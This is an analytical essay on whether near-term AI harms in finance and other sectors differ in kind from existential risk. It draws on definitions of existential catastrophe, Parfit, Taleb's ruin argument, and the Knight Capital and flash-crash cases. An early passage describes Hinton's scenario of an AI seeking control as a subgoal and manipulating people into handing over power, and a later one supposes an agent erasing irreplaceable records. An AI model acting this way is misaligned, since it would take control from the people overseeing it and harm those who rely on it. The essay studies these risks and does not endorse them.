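# Do near-term, sector-specific AI risks differ in kind from existential risk from advanced AI?

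## What is being compared, and what "different in kind" could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) already shapes decisions in lending, trading, medicine and hiring, sometimes badly. Other writing considers whether far more capable AI systems could one day kill everyone or end humanity's control over its future. Researchers, companies and governments tend to treat these as two subjects, each with its own experts and proposals, and many hold that the harms differ in kind as well as in size. This matters for public spending because, if the two have nothing in common, money spent on fixing credit models does nothing to reduce the larger danger, and a government has to choose between them or fund each separately.

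Three invented cases show the range of risks being compared. In the first, a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications, and the model refuses a woman who would have repaid, so she cannot buy the house she wanted and the bank loses a customer. In the second, a trading firm's program starts selling into a falling market, other programs react to its orders, and for an hour the prices of many shares bear little relation to what the companies are worth. In the third, an AI system more capable than the people who run it takes control from humanity.

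Nothing like the last case has happened. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had just left Google, described one route to it in a May 2023 television interview, *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, by Bennett and Cuevas. Developers give a system a reasonable goal and let it set subgoals, much as a traveller who wants to reach the airport first looks for a taxi. More control makes almost any goal easier to reach, so the system may seek control whatever its developers asked of it. Because it has learned from human writing how people manipulate one another, it might talk people into handing over power without noticing.

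The loan and the trading program are examples of sector-specific AI risk, the chance of harm from AI used in one field. The loss of control is an example of existential risk, a term with a more exact meaning than it has in everyday use.

### Existential, catastrophic and systemic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly they affect each one). Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity can be endurable, meaning that the victims can recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, meaning that they die or suffer a permanent, crippling loss. Bostrom called the six resulting categories "qualitatively distinct". For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal.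 Existential risks are both global and terminal. If the bad outcome happened, it would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or severely limit for ever what that life could achieve. Bostrom did not sort risks by probability, so a very unlikely risk can still be existential.

In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He distinguished three kinds of catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but stays locked in a terrible form. An AI takeover could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if every human being were still alive.

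In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves compares Ord's definition with a later version of Bostrom's and judges the two "essentially equivalent". Ord's definition doesn't mention extinction, as Bostrom's does, because extinction destroys potential anyway. Bostrom refers to Earth-originating intelligent life and Ord to humanity, but Ord uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents that people may create, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* Only Bostrom's definition includes permanence, though Ord's discussion also requires it.

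The definitions still differ in how much they spell out. Ord includes losses that are nearly complete, even if they leave a remote chance of recovery, and deliberately keeps the threshold vague. His remarks on timing seem to conflict. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes him as describing a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", while Convergence Analysis has collected passages in which he allows for slow ones, such as a climate disaster that people lock in long before it arrives. These views are consistent if the decisive moment is the point at which recovery becomes impossible, whether or not anyone notices. On that reading, the definition allows for both Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" pathway, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses, and her "decisive" one, in which advanced AI causes a single overwhelming event.

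Catastrophic risk lies between harms such as a refused loan and the end of humanity's prospects. It is the chance of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover, ranging from mass casualties in one event to a global disaster. Usage varies, and laws set their own thresholds. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition and that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction, so many writers use the term to include existential risks too.

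In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board (the latter two are bodies through which central banks and regulators cooperate) defined systemic risk in finance. They described it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy, meaning production, jobs and household spending. A large loss that stays with a bank's shareholders does not qualify. The definition rests on negative externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in the decision. For example, a failed bank leaves its lenders short of cash, they stop lending, and a sound manufacturer cannot pay its wages. Supervisors therefore have two jobs. Toronto Centre's *Integrating Microprudential Supervision with Macroprudential Policy* distinguishes microprudential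 work, on the risks within each firm, from macroprudential work, on the soundness of the whole system. The three bodies' report, *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments*, adds that systemic importance changes with time and circumstances, so a bank that could fail without wider harm in a calm year may be dangerous in a panic. Even when systemic harm reaches the scale of a major global recession, it still counts as endurable on Bostrom's grid.

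### The argument for a difference in kind

The view that AI harm in a sector is of another kind than existential catastrophe seldom appears as a formal argument. Put together from what its supporters say, it has three premises:

1. Harm from AI in a sector has an upper limit.
2. People can stop the harm and repair it.
3. Its causes are not those of an existential catastrophe.

These premises are supposed to show that sector-specific and existential risk differ in kind. Kasirzadeh reports that "social" and existential risks from AI are usually distinguished by locality, meaning how far the harm reaches, and severity, meaning whether it is limited and recoverable. The premises about limits and repair match these criteria.

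Harm is bounded when something identifiable caps it. On an ordinary loan, the bank's direct loss cannot exceed what the borrower owes. A trading program can lose only the money and credit its owner exposes to it, and an exchange may halt the market before all of that is lost. A good track record is weaker evidence than a cap that harm is bounded. No credit model has ever brought down an economy, which is reassuring, but this record does not show what would prevent one from doing so.

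Harm is recoverable, in the sense used here, when the affected system can return to its earlier condition, even if some victims cannot. A bank can correct a faulty credit model, score the applicants again and go on lending as before, though an applicant who lost a house because of the error may never get it back. The premise that sector-specific harms are recoverable is therefore about systems such as lending. The claim that every victim can be made whole is much stronger and, in medicine for instance, plainly false.

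The causes of the two risks appear to differ, though some of the contrast may come from the choice of examples. A credit model rejects the wrong people because its data describe them badly or because somebody set the cut-off in the wrong place. It has no goals of its own and would not resist correction. In Hinton's story, the cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, and the system gathers power as a means to its end. Kasirzadeh suggests that discussion of sudden AI catastrophe has historically centred on agents that learn by acting in an environment for reward, while work on social harms covers many other sorts of system. But if a bank gave its trading to an AI agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal with limited human direction, the type of system feared in discussions of catastrophe would be operating in a supposedly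 ordinary sector.

The argument has two further gaps. Lending is an easy case for its premises, which are general and so must also hold where one mistake can kill a great many people. And even if the argument is right that a harm is limited and repairable in itself, that harm could still make an existential catastrophe more likely, as a financial crisis would if it pushed nuclear-armed states towards war. Writers on the subject call such a harm an existential risk factor.

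### Four meanings of "in kind"

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "in kind" means, and people who use the phrase have at least four things in mind.

It can refer to a threshold of size. The clearest version comes from definitions based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, proposed a definition on these lines, and Greaves works through several. In one of the simplest, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

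E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

where V is value, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. The left side is what the world can expect to lose if C happens; the bracket on the right is what it can expect to lose by extinction. Suppose extinction would cost 100 units. An event that costs 60 is then an existential catastrophe if α is 50% and falls short if α is 90%. Greaves thinks either figure reasonable and regards the vagueness as a faithful copy of the concept's own. But a line that one may draw at 50 or at 90 marks a place on a continuous scale. An event that costs 89 units has far more in common with one that costs 91 than with a refused loan, so size alone supports only a weak sense of "in kind".

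Irreversibility is separate from size and might draw a sharper line. Greaves shows this with a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an enormous number of people this century, more than are expected to live after 2200, and has them tortured throughout their lives. The sadist then dies and the world returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but it is temporary. Greaves says one might want to exclude such a case by adding a condition of permanence to the definition. However, harms lower on Bostrom's grid can also be permanent, as a fatal car crash is for the driver. Existential risk is different because humanity as a whole cannot recover.

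Some people mean that the risks have different causes. Hinton sorted risks this way in his television interview, where he listed fake news, polarisation, lost jobs and discrimination, then turned to "a different risk", superintelligent AI taking control. The definitions of existential risk don't support this reading, because they refer only to outcomes. Bostrom's list of ways the world might end includes badly programmed superintelligence, nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids, which have hardly any causes in common. The claim that existential risk from AI has its own causes therefore needs evidence from how AI systems work.

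Last, the risks could differ in kind because they need different remedies. Bostrom argued that ordinary risk management fails for existential risks. People learned to live with epidemics, car accidents and dangerous animals by trial and error, but an error that ends humanity leaves no chance to try again. Much of the protection against a bad credit model relies on correcting mistakes after they happen. An applicant complains, a regulator investigates, and the bank pays and changes the model. Remedies can still overlap, because testing a system before anyone relies on it makes sense whether the worst outcome is a wrongly refused loan or a loss of control.

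Two risks can differ in kind in some of these senses but not in others, as two possible nuclear wars illustrate. Bostrom held that an all-out war between the United States and Russia might be an existential catastrophe, but that a smaller one, such as between India and Pakistan, would not be, since humanity's potential would survive it. If he is right, the wars differ in size and in whether humanity can recover, but not much in cause, since both begin with hostile states that hold the same type of weapon. The remedies partly coincide, since arms control and reliable communication between enemies help with both, but only the smaller war would leave humanity able to learn from it. The difference in outcome does not make the two wars unrelated problems. Likewise, the harm from a failed trading program and from an AI system that escapes control could differ greatly in size and permanence and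 still share a cause.

### Who draws the distinction, and why

The best-known statement of the division came on 2 May 2023, when Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) interviewed Hinton about his departure from Google. Tapper asked whether he wished he had given more support to earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and Google had forced her out in 2020. Hinton replied that those critics had "rather different concerns from mine", and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. His answer combines two claims. The first, that the concerns are different, suggests a difference in subject or cause, while the second ranks them on a single scale of seriousness.

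Three days later Bennett and Cuevas published the interview in which Hinton answered the charge that such talk distracts from misinformation, fraud and discrimination. He said that those concerns were very important and that people should work on them too, but that he wanted to add another threat to the list. One of his reasons was that a takeover by machines would hurt the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans alike, so he thought governments might cooperate against it as they had to reduce the risk of nuclear war. He had made the same point to CNN, contrasting takeover with the use of robots in war, where he expected agreement to be very hard. This claim about remedies is debatable, because a shared danger gives states a reason to cooperate, but each may also fear falling behind while it waits for the others.

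Fortune (2023) reported critics' worries that talk of superhuman machines, which did not yet exist, was drawing attention away from safeguards on current products. Courthouse News's version of the same report added that those products had already caused harm. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at the company, especially after Gebru's removal.

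These critics accept the division but reverse the ranking, putting documented harm ahead of what they regard as speculation. Their objection is about probability and evidence. It may be a good reason to spend money differently, but it does not settle whether the risks differ in kind, because a risk's probability does not determine its type. Since both camps accepted the division, neither had much reason to examine it, and Kasirzadeh finds that the relationship between the two sorts of risk has received little serious study. She traces part of the split to outlook. Prominent writers on superintelligence often subscribe to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, or to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Some people who work on discrimination or surveillance find those views objectionable or irrelevant.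 That would explain why the two groups seldom work together, but it is not evidence that the harms they study are unconnected.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to Bostrom's grid itself, because it puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category and excludes genocide by definition as merely local. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable, and that a conventional world war would be extremely horrible even though humanity could eventually recover from it. This answers the charge of indifference, but he also conceded that such a war could be terminal for a persecuted people, whose loss would then be as permanent as any on the grid.

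## Whether irreversible loss is a separate kind of harm

Permanent loss occurs at every scale, from a fatal car crash upwards, so anyone who treats human extinction as a separate kind of harm has to explain why. Philosophers have mostly pointed to how much extinction would destroy. A separate argument, from the mathematics of gambling and insurance, concerns what happens when people take the same risk repeatedly.

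### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the step from the 99% war to extinction was "very much greater" than the step from peace to the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

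Counting only deaths gives the opposite result. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and extinction kills only 80 million more. But Parfit was counting the future that extinction would prevent. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes a conservative estimate from Bostrom of at least 10^16 future human lives, more than a million times the number of people the 99% war would kill.

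Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would regret the happiness that never came about. The second group cares little about total happiness but a great deal about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and would expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries.

His conclusion depends on several assumptions, and the easiest to overlook is that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild. The podcast Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* makes it explicit. Let N be the value of the lives of people now alive, F the value of the future, and p the chance that the survivors recover fully. Suppose also that peace secures the future and that a failed recovery forfeits it. Then the two steps cost:

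peace to the 99% war: 0.99N + (1 − p)F

the 99% war to extinction: 0.01N + pF

If F is vastly larger than N, the step to extinction is the greater loss only when p, the chance of recovery, is above about one half. At a 90% chance of recovery, it is about nine times as great. At 30%, the war that spares 1% of humanity accounts for most of the loss, for Parfit's own reason: humanity would probably lose its future. *Extinction of the human species* gives grounds for thinking that some people would survive almost anything, since extinction would require killing virtually everyone across very different environments. But the survivors might still be unable to rebuild. Parfit's argument depends on whether humanity can recover, and extinction is only the clearest way of losing that ability.

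The future must also be long. The philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on this in *High Risk, Low Reward*. In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same chance r of extinction. At the start of any century the world has reached, the expected value of that century and all later ones is v/r. At a risk of 20%, that is five centuries' worth, far less than the ten million centuries in a billion years. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, they lower the chance of extinction by r × f and so gain r × f × v/r, which is f × v. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth no more than one century of human life. Even if each century is worth more than the last by a fixed amount, the gain is at most v/r.

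Extinction can still be far worse than near-extinction in this model, but the gap is no longer astronomical. Thorstad allows one exception, a "time of perils" in which risk is high now but soon falls to a permanently low level, though he thinks this is unlikely. Writers who call existential risk both very high and overwhelmingly important to reduce therefore need to explain why it would fall.

### Whether the missing future counts

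Some philosophers deny that the absence of a future is a loss, even if that future would have been long. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist aren't there to miss anything. On the strictest version, the only additional loss in going from the 99% war to extinction is 80 million lives.

Parfit's reply to the person-affecting view was the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on when their parents meet and conceive, and a large policy change alters that for almost everyone. If a country uses up its resources and leaves its descendants poor, those descendants would not have existed under a thriftier policy. The policy is therefore not worse for any of them, provided their lives are worth living, yet it seems plainly wrong. Parfit concluded that morality needs some principle about the quality and quantity of lives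 that doesn't depend on harm to particular people. He admitted that he hadn't found one free of absurd results, so his reply weakens the person-affecting view without supplying a complete theory to replace it.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies contractualism, on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably object to any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons against extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and traumatise them. She argues that only the last two count, because only they give an actual person grounds for complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, draw on Parfit's later work to reply that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it isn't better for that person than never existing.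 Future people might then have some claim to exist, though not one equal to an existing person's claim to help. This leaves the size of the loss open, because contractualists usually compare individual complaints rather than adding them up, so the enormous number of possible people may carry little weight.

Others doubt that more human life would be good. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes antinatalism as the view that extinction is better even if future people would be happy and harm nobody. Few people go that far, but some have a milder worry about the quality of future lives. Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, points out that a dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia if enough people lived in it. Someone who objects to extinction only because it reduces total net happiness would then have to regret losing the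 dystopia more than losing the utopia, which is hard to believe.

Someone could also object that, even if extinction would be the greater loss, a sick child has a claim on help that a merely possible person lacks. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, replies that civilisation can solve its other problems only if it survives. This is a good reason to value survival, and person-affecting philosophers could accept much of it, since today's children have problems to solve too. But it doesn't establish how much present suffering a government should leave untreated in return for a small reduction in existential risk.

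### What people say when asked

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about most people. They asked participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% killed, or between 80% and everybody killed. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

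The researchers randomly gave some participants one of four different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people without killing anyone. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the chance of recovery after the lesser catastrophe. The last described a very long future, free of war and crime and much happier than today, which humanity would reach unless everyone died.

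| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. As Parfit predicted, most people given the original version did not find extinction uniquely bad. All the other versions raised the share in both public samples, though the rise for sterilisation in the United States fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that, without prompting, people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences.

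That reading is plausible for the zebras, where sympathy for the victims is presumably weaker. The reminder and the utopian version are harder to interpret because both also mention recovery, and the plain version does not. Some participants may have thought a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would end civilisation anyway, so they could share Parfit's values and still call that catastrophe the bigger step. The utopian version includes all of his factual assumptions, and the quarter to a third of the public samples who still disagreed with him may come closest to a real moral disagreement. The group devoted to reducing existential risk was small (71 people), and the researchers chose them for that commitment, so their near-unanimity is not independent support for it.

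*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly two-thirds of its American participants, and a slightly larger share of its Chinese participants, said extinction within a century would be bad. But when 251 Americans ranked eight public issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another American sample, the median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to reach 30% before prevention should be society's highest priority.

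In a further experiment, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5% but didn't change participants' choices between extinction and other issues. People don't seem to set priorities by multiplying badness by probability. Coleman and colleagues suggest that concern for present suffering may explain part of this, though they didn't examine it closely.

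### The argument from ruin

On Parfit's argument, extinction is far worse than other disasters, but the loss is measured in the same terms, happiness or achievement, so the argument alone supports only a difference in size. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give a reason to treat irreversible loss differently that doesn't start from the value of future people.

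They separate localised harm, which doesn't spread, from ruin, a loss from which the system cannot recover. Their basic example of ruin is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can no longer play. A gambler who loses a tenth of it can keep playing and may win it back if the odds favour him. They call ruin an absorbing barrier, meaning that a process stops when it reaches it, even if it would have gone well afterwards.

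A country with a 1% chance each year of losing a tenth of that year's output loses an average of 0.1% of output a year (1% of 10%). Over a long period, its losses settle near that average, so the government can budget for them. A hundred such countries could also insure one another. If each paid 0.1% of its output into a fund, the fund would collect enough each year to cover the one loss they should expect.

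Now suppose the 1% is the annual chance of ruin, after which the country never produces anything again. Its chance of surviving 69 years is about 50%, and its chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Of a hundred such countries, about 63 would be ruined within the century, and no fund could help them because nobody would be left to receive the money.

The chance of getting through the century without any event is the same 37% in both cases, but what happens after an event differs. The country at risk of ruin produces, on average, about 63 of a possible 100 years of output. No single country should expect that average, since some would produce for the full century and others would stop in the third year. Humanity goes through the series only once, so it would get one of these outcomes rather than the average.

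This explains how a risk that looks acceptable each time can be unacceptable when taken repeatedly. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a one in ten thousand chance of ruin. Ten thousand exposures leave the same 37% chance of survival, and with enough further exposures ruin becomes almost certain. They also argue that a clean record is poor evidence about such risks, because nobody gathers data after ruin. A calm record can mislead even about ordinary crises. They cite the stable years before 2008, when financial firms were growing more dependent on one another but statistics from the period did not show it. Averaging assumes that losses are reasonably independent. If all hundred countries in the insurance scheme suffered their loss in the same year, the fund would cover a hundredth of the total.

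Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm of ruin as infinite, since it lasts for ever. Any chance of ruin, however small, then outweighs every finite benefit, so there is no point in weighing harms against benefits. This step is much weaker. Even a billion habitable years is finite. And if every chance of ruin carries infinite harm, a one-in-ten chance is no worse than one in a billion, and a policy-maker who cannot bring either to zero has no way to choose between them. Taleb and colleagues soften the rule by treating some risks as zero for practical purposes, such as the natural variations that the Earth has survived for three billion years. That is sensible, but it brings back the judgements of probability that treating ruin as infinite was supposed to make unnecessary.

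The arithmetic of repeated risk depends on the risk persisting, not on the infinity. If a yearly chance of ruin starts at 1% and then halves every year, the chance of escaping ruin forever is about 98%. Thorstad's time of perils is one such possibility, and it gives people a reason to reduce the yearly risk early, even if they can never eliminate it.

### Irreversible for whom

Taleb and colleagues accept that one gambler's ruin has the same mathematical form as the end of the world, but they add a condition of scale. Whether one person risks everything he owns is mostly his own affair, while public policy has to prevent ruin that is both irreversible and widespread. They therefore place small amounts of nuclear power under ordinary risk management, since an accident would do severe but local damage, and reserve their precautionary rule for genetically modified crops, which they think could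 spread beyond control. Whether they are right about crops is a separate dispute, but the distinction between local and systemic ruin is itself hard to apply in some cases.

A bankrupt family has run into the gambler's barrier, but the household can often recover because a court can cancel debts, relatives can lend, and the parents can earn again. A daughter who left school to support the others may never get those years back, so a bankruptcy the household recovers from can still be an irreversible loss for her.

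A firm that collapses usually doesn't return, but the economy carries on as competitors buy its machines, its staff look for other jobs, and its customers shop elsewhere. The collapse of a banking system is a harder case because recovery can take years, but a government and a central bank outside the system can lend to it or rebuild it.

If a language's last speaker dies and no one has recorded it, the language cannot be recovered. Other languages don't replace it in the way that one bakery replaces another. Many people value such things for more than their usefulness. *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects* reports experiments in which participants thought it more wrong to destroy things valuable in themselves than things valuable only for what they bring. Whether those things could think or feel did not explain the difference, though concern for other people's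 welfare was still the strongest influence on participants' answers. The loss of a language is therefore small in scope but permanent, and the survival of other languages doesn't make up for it. It is not existential, because humanity can still speak, remember and make new languages.

In each of these cases, somebody outside the damaged system survives and can often repair it, replace it or at least learn from its end. Humanity has nobody outside it who could do the same. That is a better reason for setting existential loss apart than permanence alone, which it shares with the dead language and the daughter's missed schooling. A loss is existential only if humanity as a whole permanently loses the capacity to recover. An AI agent that erases a company's only copy of its records does irreversible damage, but by this standard it comes nowhere near an existential catastrophe. Sector-specific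 harm is not guaranteed to be recoverable either, because it stays recoverable only as long as something outside the damaged part can restore it.

Ord counts a permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. People living under one might be fed and even fairly content, but they could never choose another future, which shows why the capacity to choose matters more than survival. It would be hard to know that such a regime was permanent, since people living under it couldn't observe that it would never fall. A regime with a steady 1% chance of collapse each year has a 63% chance of falling within a century, and given enough time it is almost certain to fall. To be permanent, it would have to push that chance towards zero and keep it there despite rebellions, succession disputes and its own mistakes.

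A dictatorship that lasted a thousand years and then fell would not count as an irreversible loss if humanity could recover afterwards. It would have taken up one millionth of the billion years Parfit thought humanity might have left, but about forty generations would have lived and died under it.

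## What limits the damage of an AI failure in finance

Finance has more outside help to call on than most sectors, because people have lost money in it for centuries and governments have had to deal with the results. If a faulty AI model loses money for a bank or a trading firm, several safeguards could limit the harm to the wider economy. For a large loss, they would apply in roughly the following order.

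| Limit | What it stops | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Money exposed | A loss larger than the sum lent or invested | The lender or investor, before handing over the money |
| Position limits | A trader or program building up holdings beyond a set size | The trading firm |
| Trading halts | Selling that sets off more selling | The exchange |
| Cancelled trades | Losses from trades at absurd prices | The exchanges and the brokers' regulator |
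| Bank capital | Losses reaching depositors and other creditors | Shareholders, who supply it, and regulators, who set the minimum |
| Deposit insurance | Depositors rushing to withdraw their money | The insurer, usually with the government behind it |
| Central-bank lending | The failure of a sound bank that has run out of cash | The central bank |
| Resolution | The disorderly collapse of a bank that cannot be saved | The authority with legal power to take the bank over |

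### The ceiling on a loan

Banks commonly estimate what they will lose on a loan with a short formula:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost after default × exposure

Exposure is the amount the borrower owes at the time of default. Suppose a bank lends £100 million to a property company. It thinks the company has a 1% chance of defaulting and expects to lose 40% of the money if that happens, since it could sell the company's buildings to recover the rest. Its expected loss is 1% × 40% × £100 million, or £0.4 million. Its maximum loss is £100 million, which it would reach only if the company defaulted and the buildings proved worthless.

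The £0.4 million is an average over many such loans, and the bank covers it with the interest it charges. This loan will probably cost the bank nothing, but if it goes wrong it will cost roughly £40 million.

Now suppose an AI model produced the 1% estimate, and the true chance of default was 5%. The expected loss is then £2 million, so the bank has charged too little interest and will lose money on loans of this type. A bad model can make losses more frequent, but the maximum loss on this loan is still £100 million because the model's error doesn't change how much the company agreed to borrow.

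This limit is the best reason to call AI harm in finance bounded, but it applies to each loan, and a model may approve thousands. If a model approves £20 billion of lending, the bank could lose up to £20 billion, which may be more than it can afford. Losses normally stay far below the total lent because borrowers default at different times and for different reasons, but this protection weakens if many lenders rely on the same faulty model.

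The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) described the use of AI in managing credit risk as at an early stage overall. Some lenders were already using established techniques, such as models built from many small decision trees, to screen and score applicants and set prices.

### How a trading program raises its own exposure

A bank fixes the size of a loan before it hands over the money. A trading program, by contrast, decides how much to buy or sell as it goes along, and every order can add to the exposure. If a faulty program keeps buying at a steady rate, the loss is roughly

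share of value lost × rate of buying × time until somebody or something stops it

Suppose a faulty program buys £10 million of unwanted shares a minute, and the firm later sells them for 7% less than it paid. If the firm stops the program after one minute, it loses £0.7 million. If it takes 45 minutes, the same fault costs it £31.5 million.

Some trades also have no limit on how much they can lose. An investor who buys a share for £10 can lose only £10. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and has to buy it back later, hoping that the price will have fallen. If the short seller sold at £10 and the price rises to £50, the loss is £40, and it keeps growing if the price rises further.

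Trading firms set position limits, which cap how much a trader, a program or an account may hold. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had such a limit on 1 August 2012. The program that failed that morning was fixed-rule software rather than modern AI, but its failure shows how quickly exposure can grow. The details come from the settlement order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

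According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

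In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the program. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and so kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

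The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never linked that limit to anything that could stop new orders. Its monitoring tool relied on a person to watch the screen, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted within about a second. Senior staff noticed the positions growing but could not quickly tell which source was responsible, because the account held trades from several.

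Knight's engineers then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which turned on Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It had also missed a chance to prevent the losses before trading began, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

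Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

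The stock market carried on, and Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm the following year. This supports the view that the damage from a failure inside one firm usually stays close to that firm. It is weaker evidence that position limits work, because Knight's limit had no effect. The positions stopped growing only when Knight stopped sending orders. If the losses had exceeded Knight's own funds, the firms that had traded with it or lent to it might have had to bear the rest.

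### Pausing a market and undoing its trades

A firm's own controls may also be too narrow when many programs react to one another. American markets had a severe case of this in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which again involved automated trading from before modern AI. The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now).

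Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. they fell more than 5% further within minutes. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes one trader who was selling futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to protect against losses elsewhere. Between about 2:32 and 2:51 this trader averaged 9% of the volume in those futures, selling both as the price fell and as it recovered. Sell orders far outnumbered buy orders, and some of the most active traders partly withdrew from the market.

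The danger at such a moment comes partly from stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. Suppose three investors have set stops at 100, 99 and 98. A fall to 100 triggers the first sale, which may push the price to 99 and trigger the second, and so on, though nobody has learned anything new about the companies. The futures exchange's software checked for such chains and paused trading if the waiting stop-loss orders would have moved the price by more than six points, a little over half a percent at that day's prices.

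The software paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. CME Group, which runs the exchange, said the pause was meant to let more buyers and sellers come in. When trading resumed, buyers were offering 1,056.50, and within three minutes the price rose more than 40 points to 1,097.

The timing suggests that the pause helped, although the price might have recovered without it. The pause did not protect every share. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price, but some traded for as little as one cent. Those trades were made at stub quotes, absurdly low or high prices that market makers had entered to satisfy the rules, expecting nobody to trade at them. Market makers are firms that undertake to quote prices for both buying and selling. Once the real buyers had gone, automatic sell orders reached the stub quotes. Investors were still trading against them between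 2:50 and 2:55, several minutes after the futures market had reopened.

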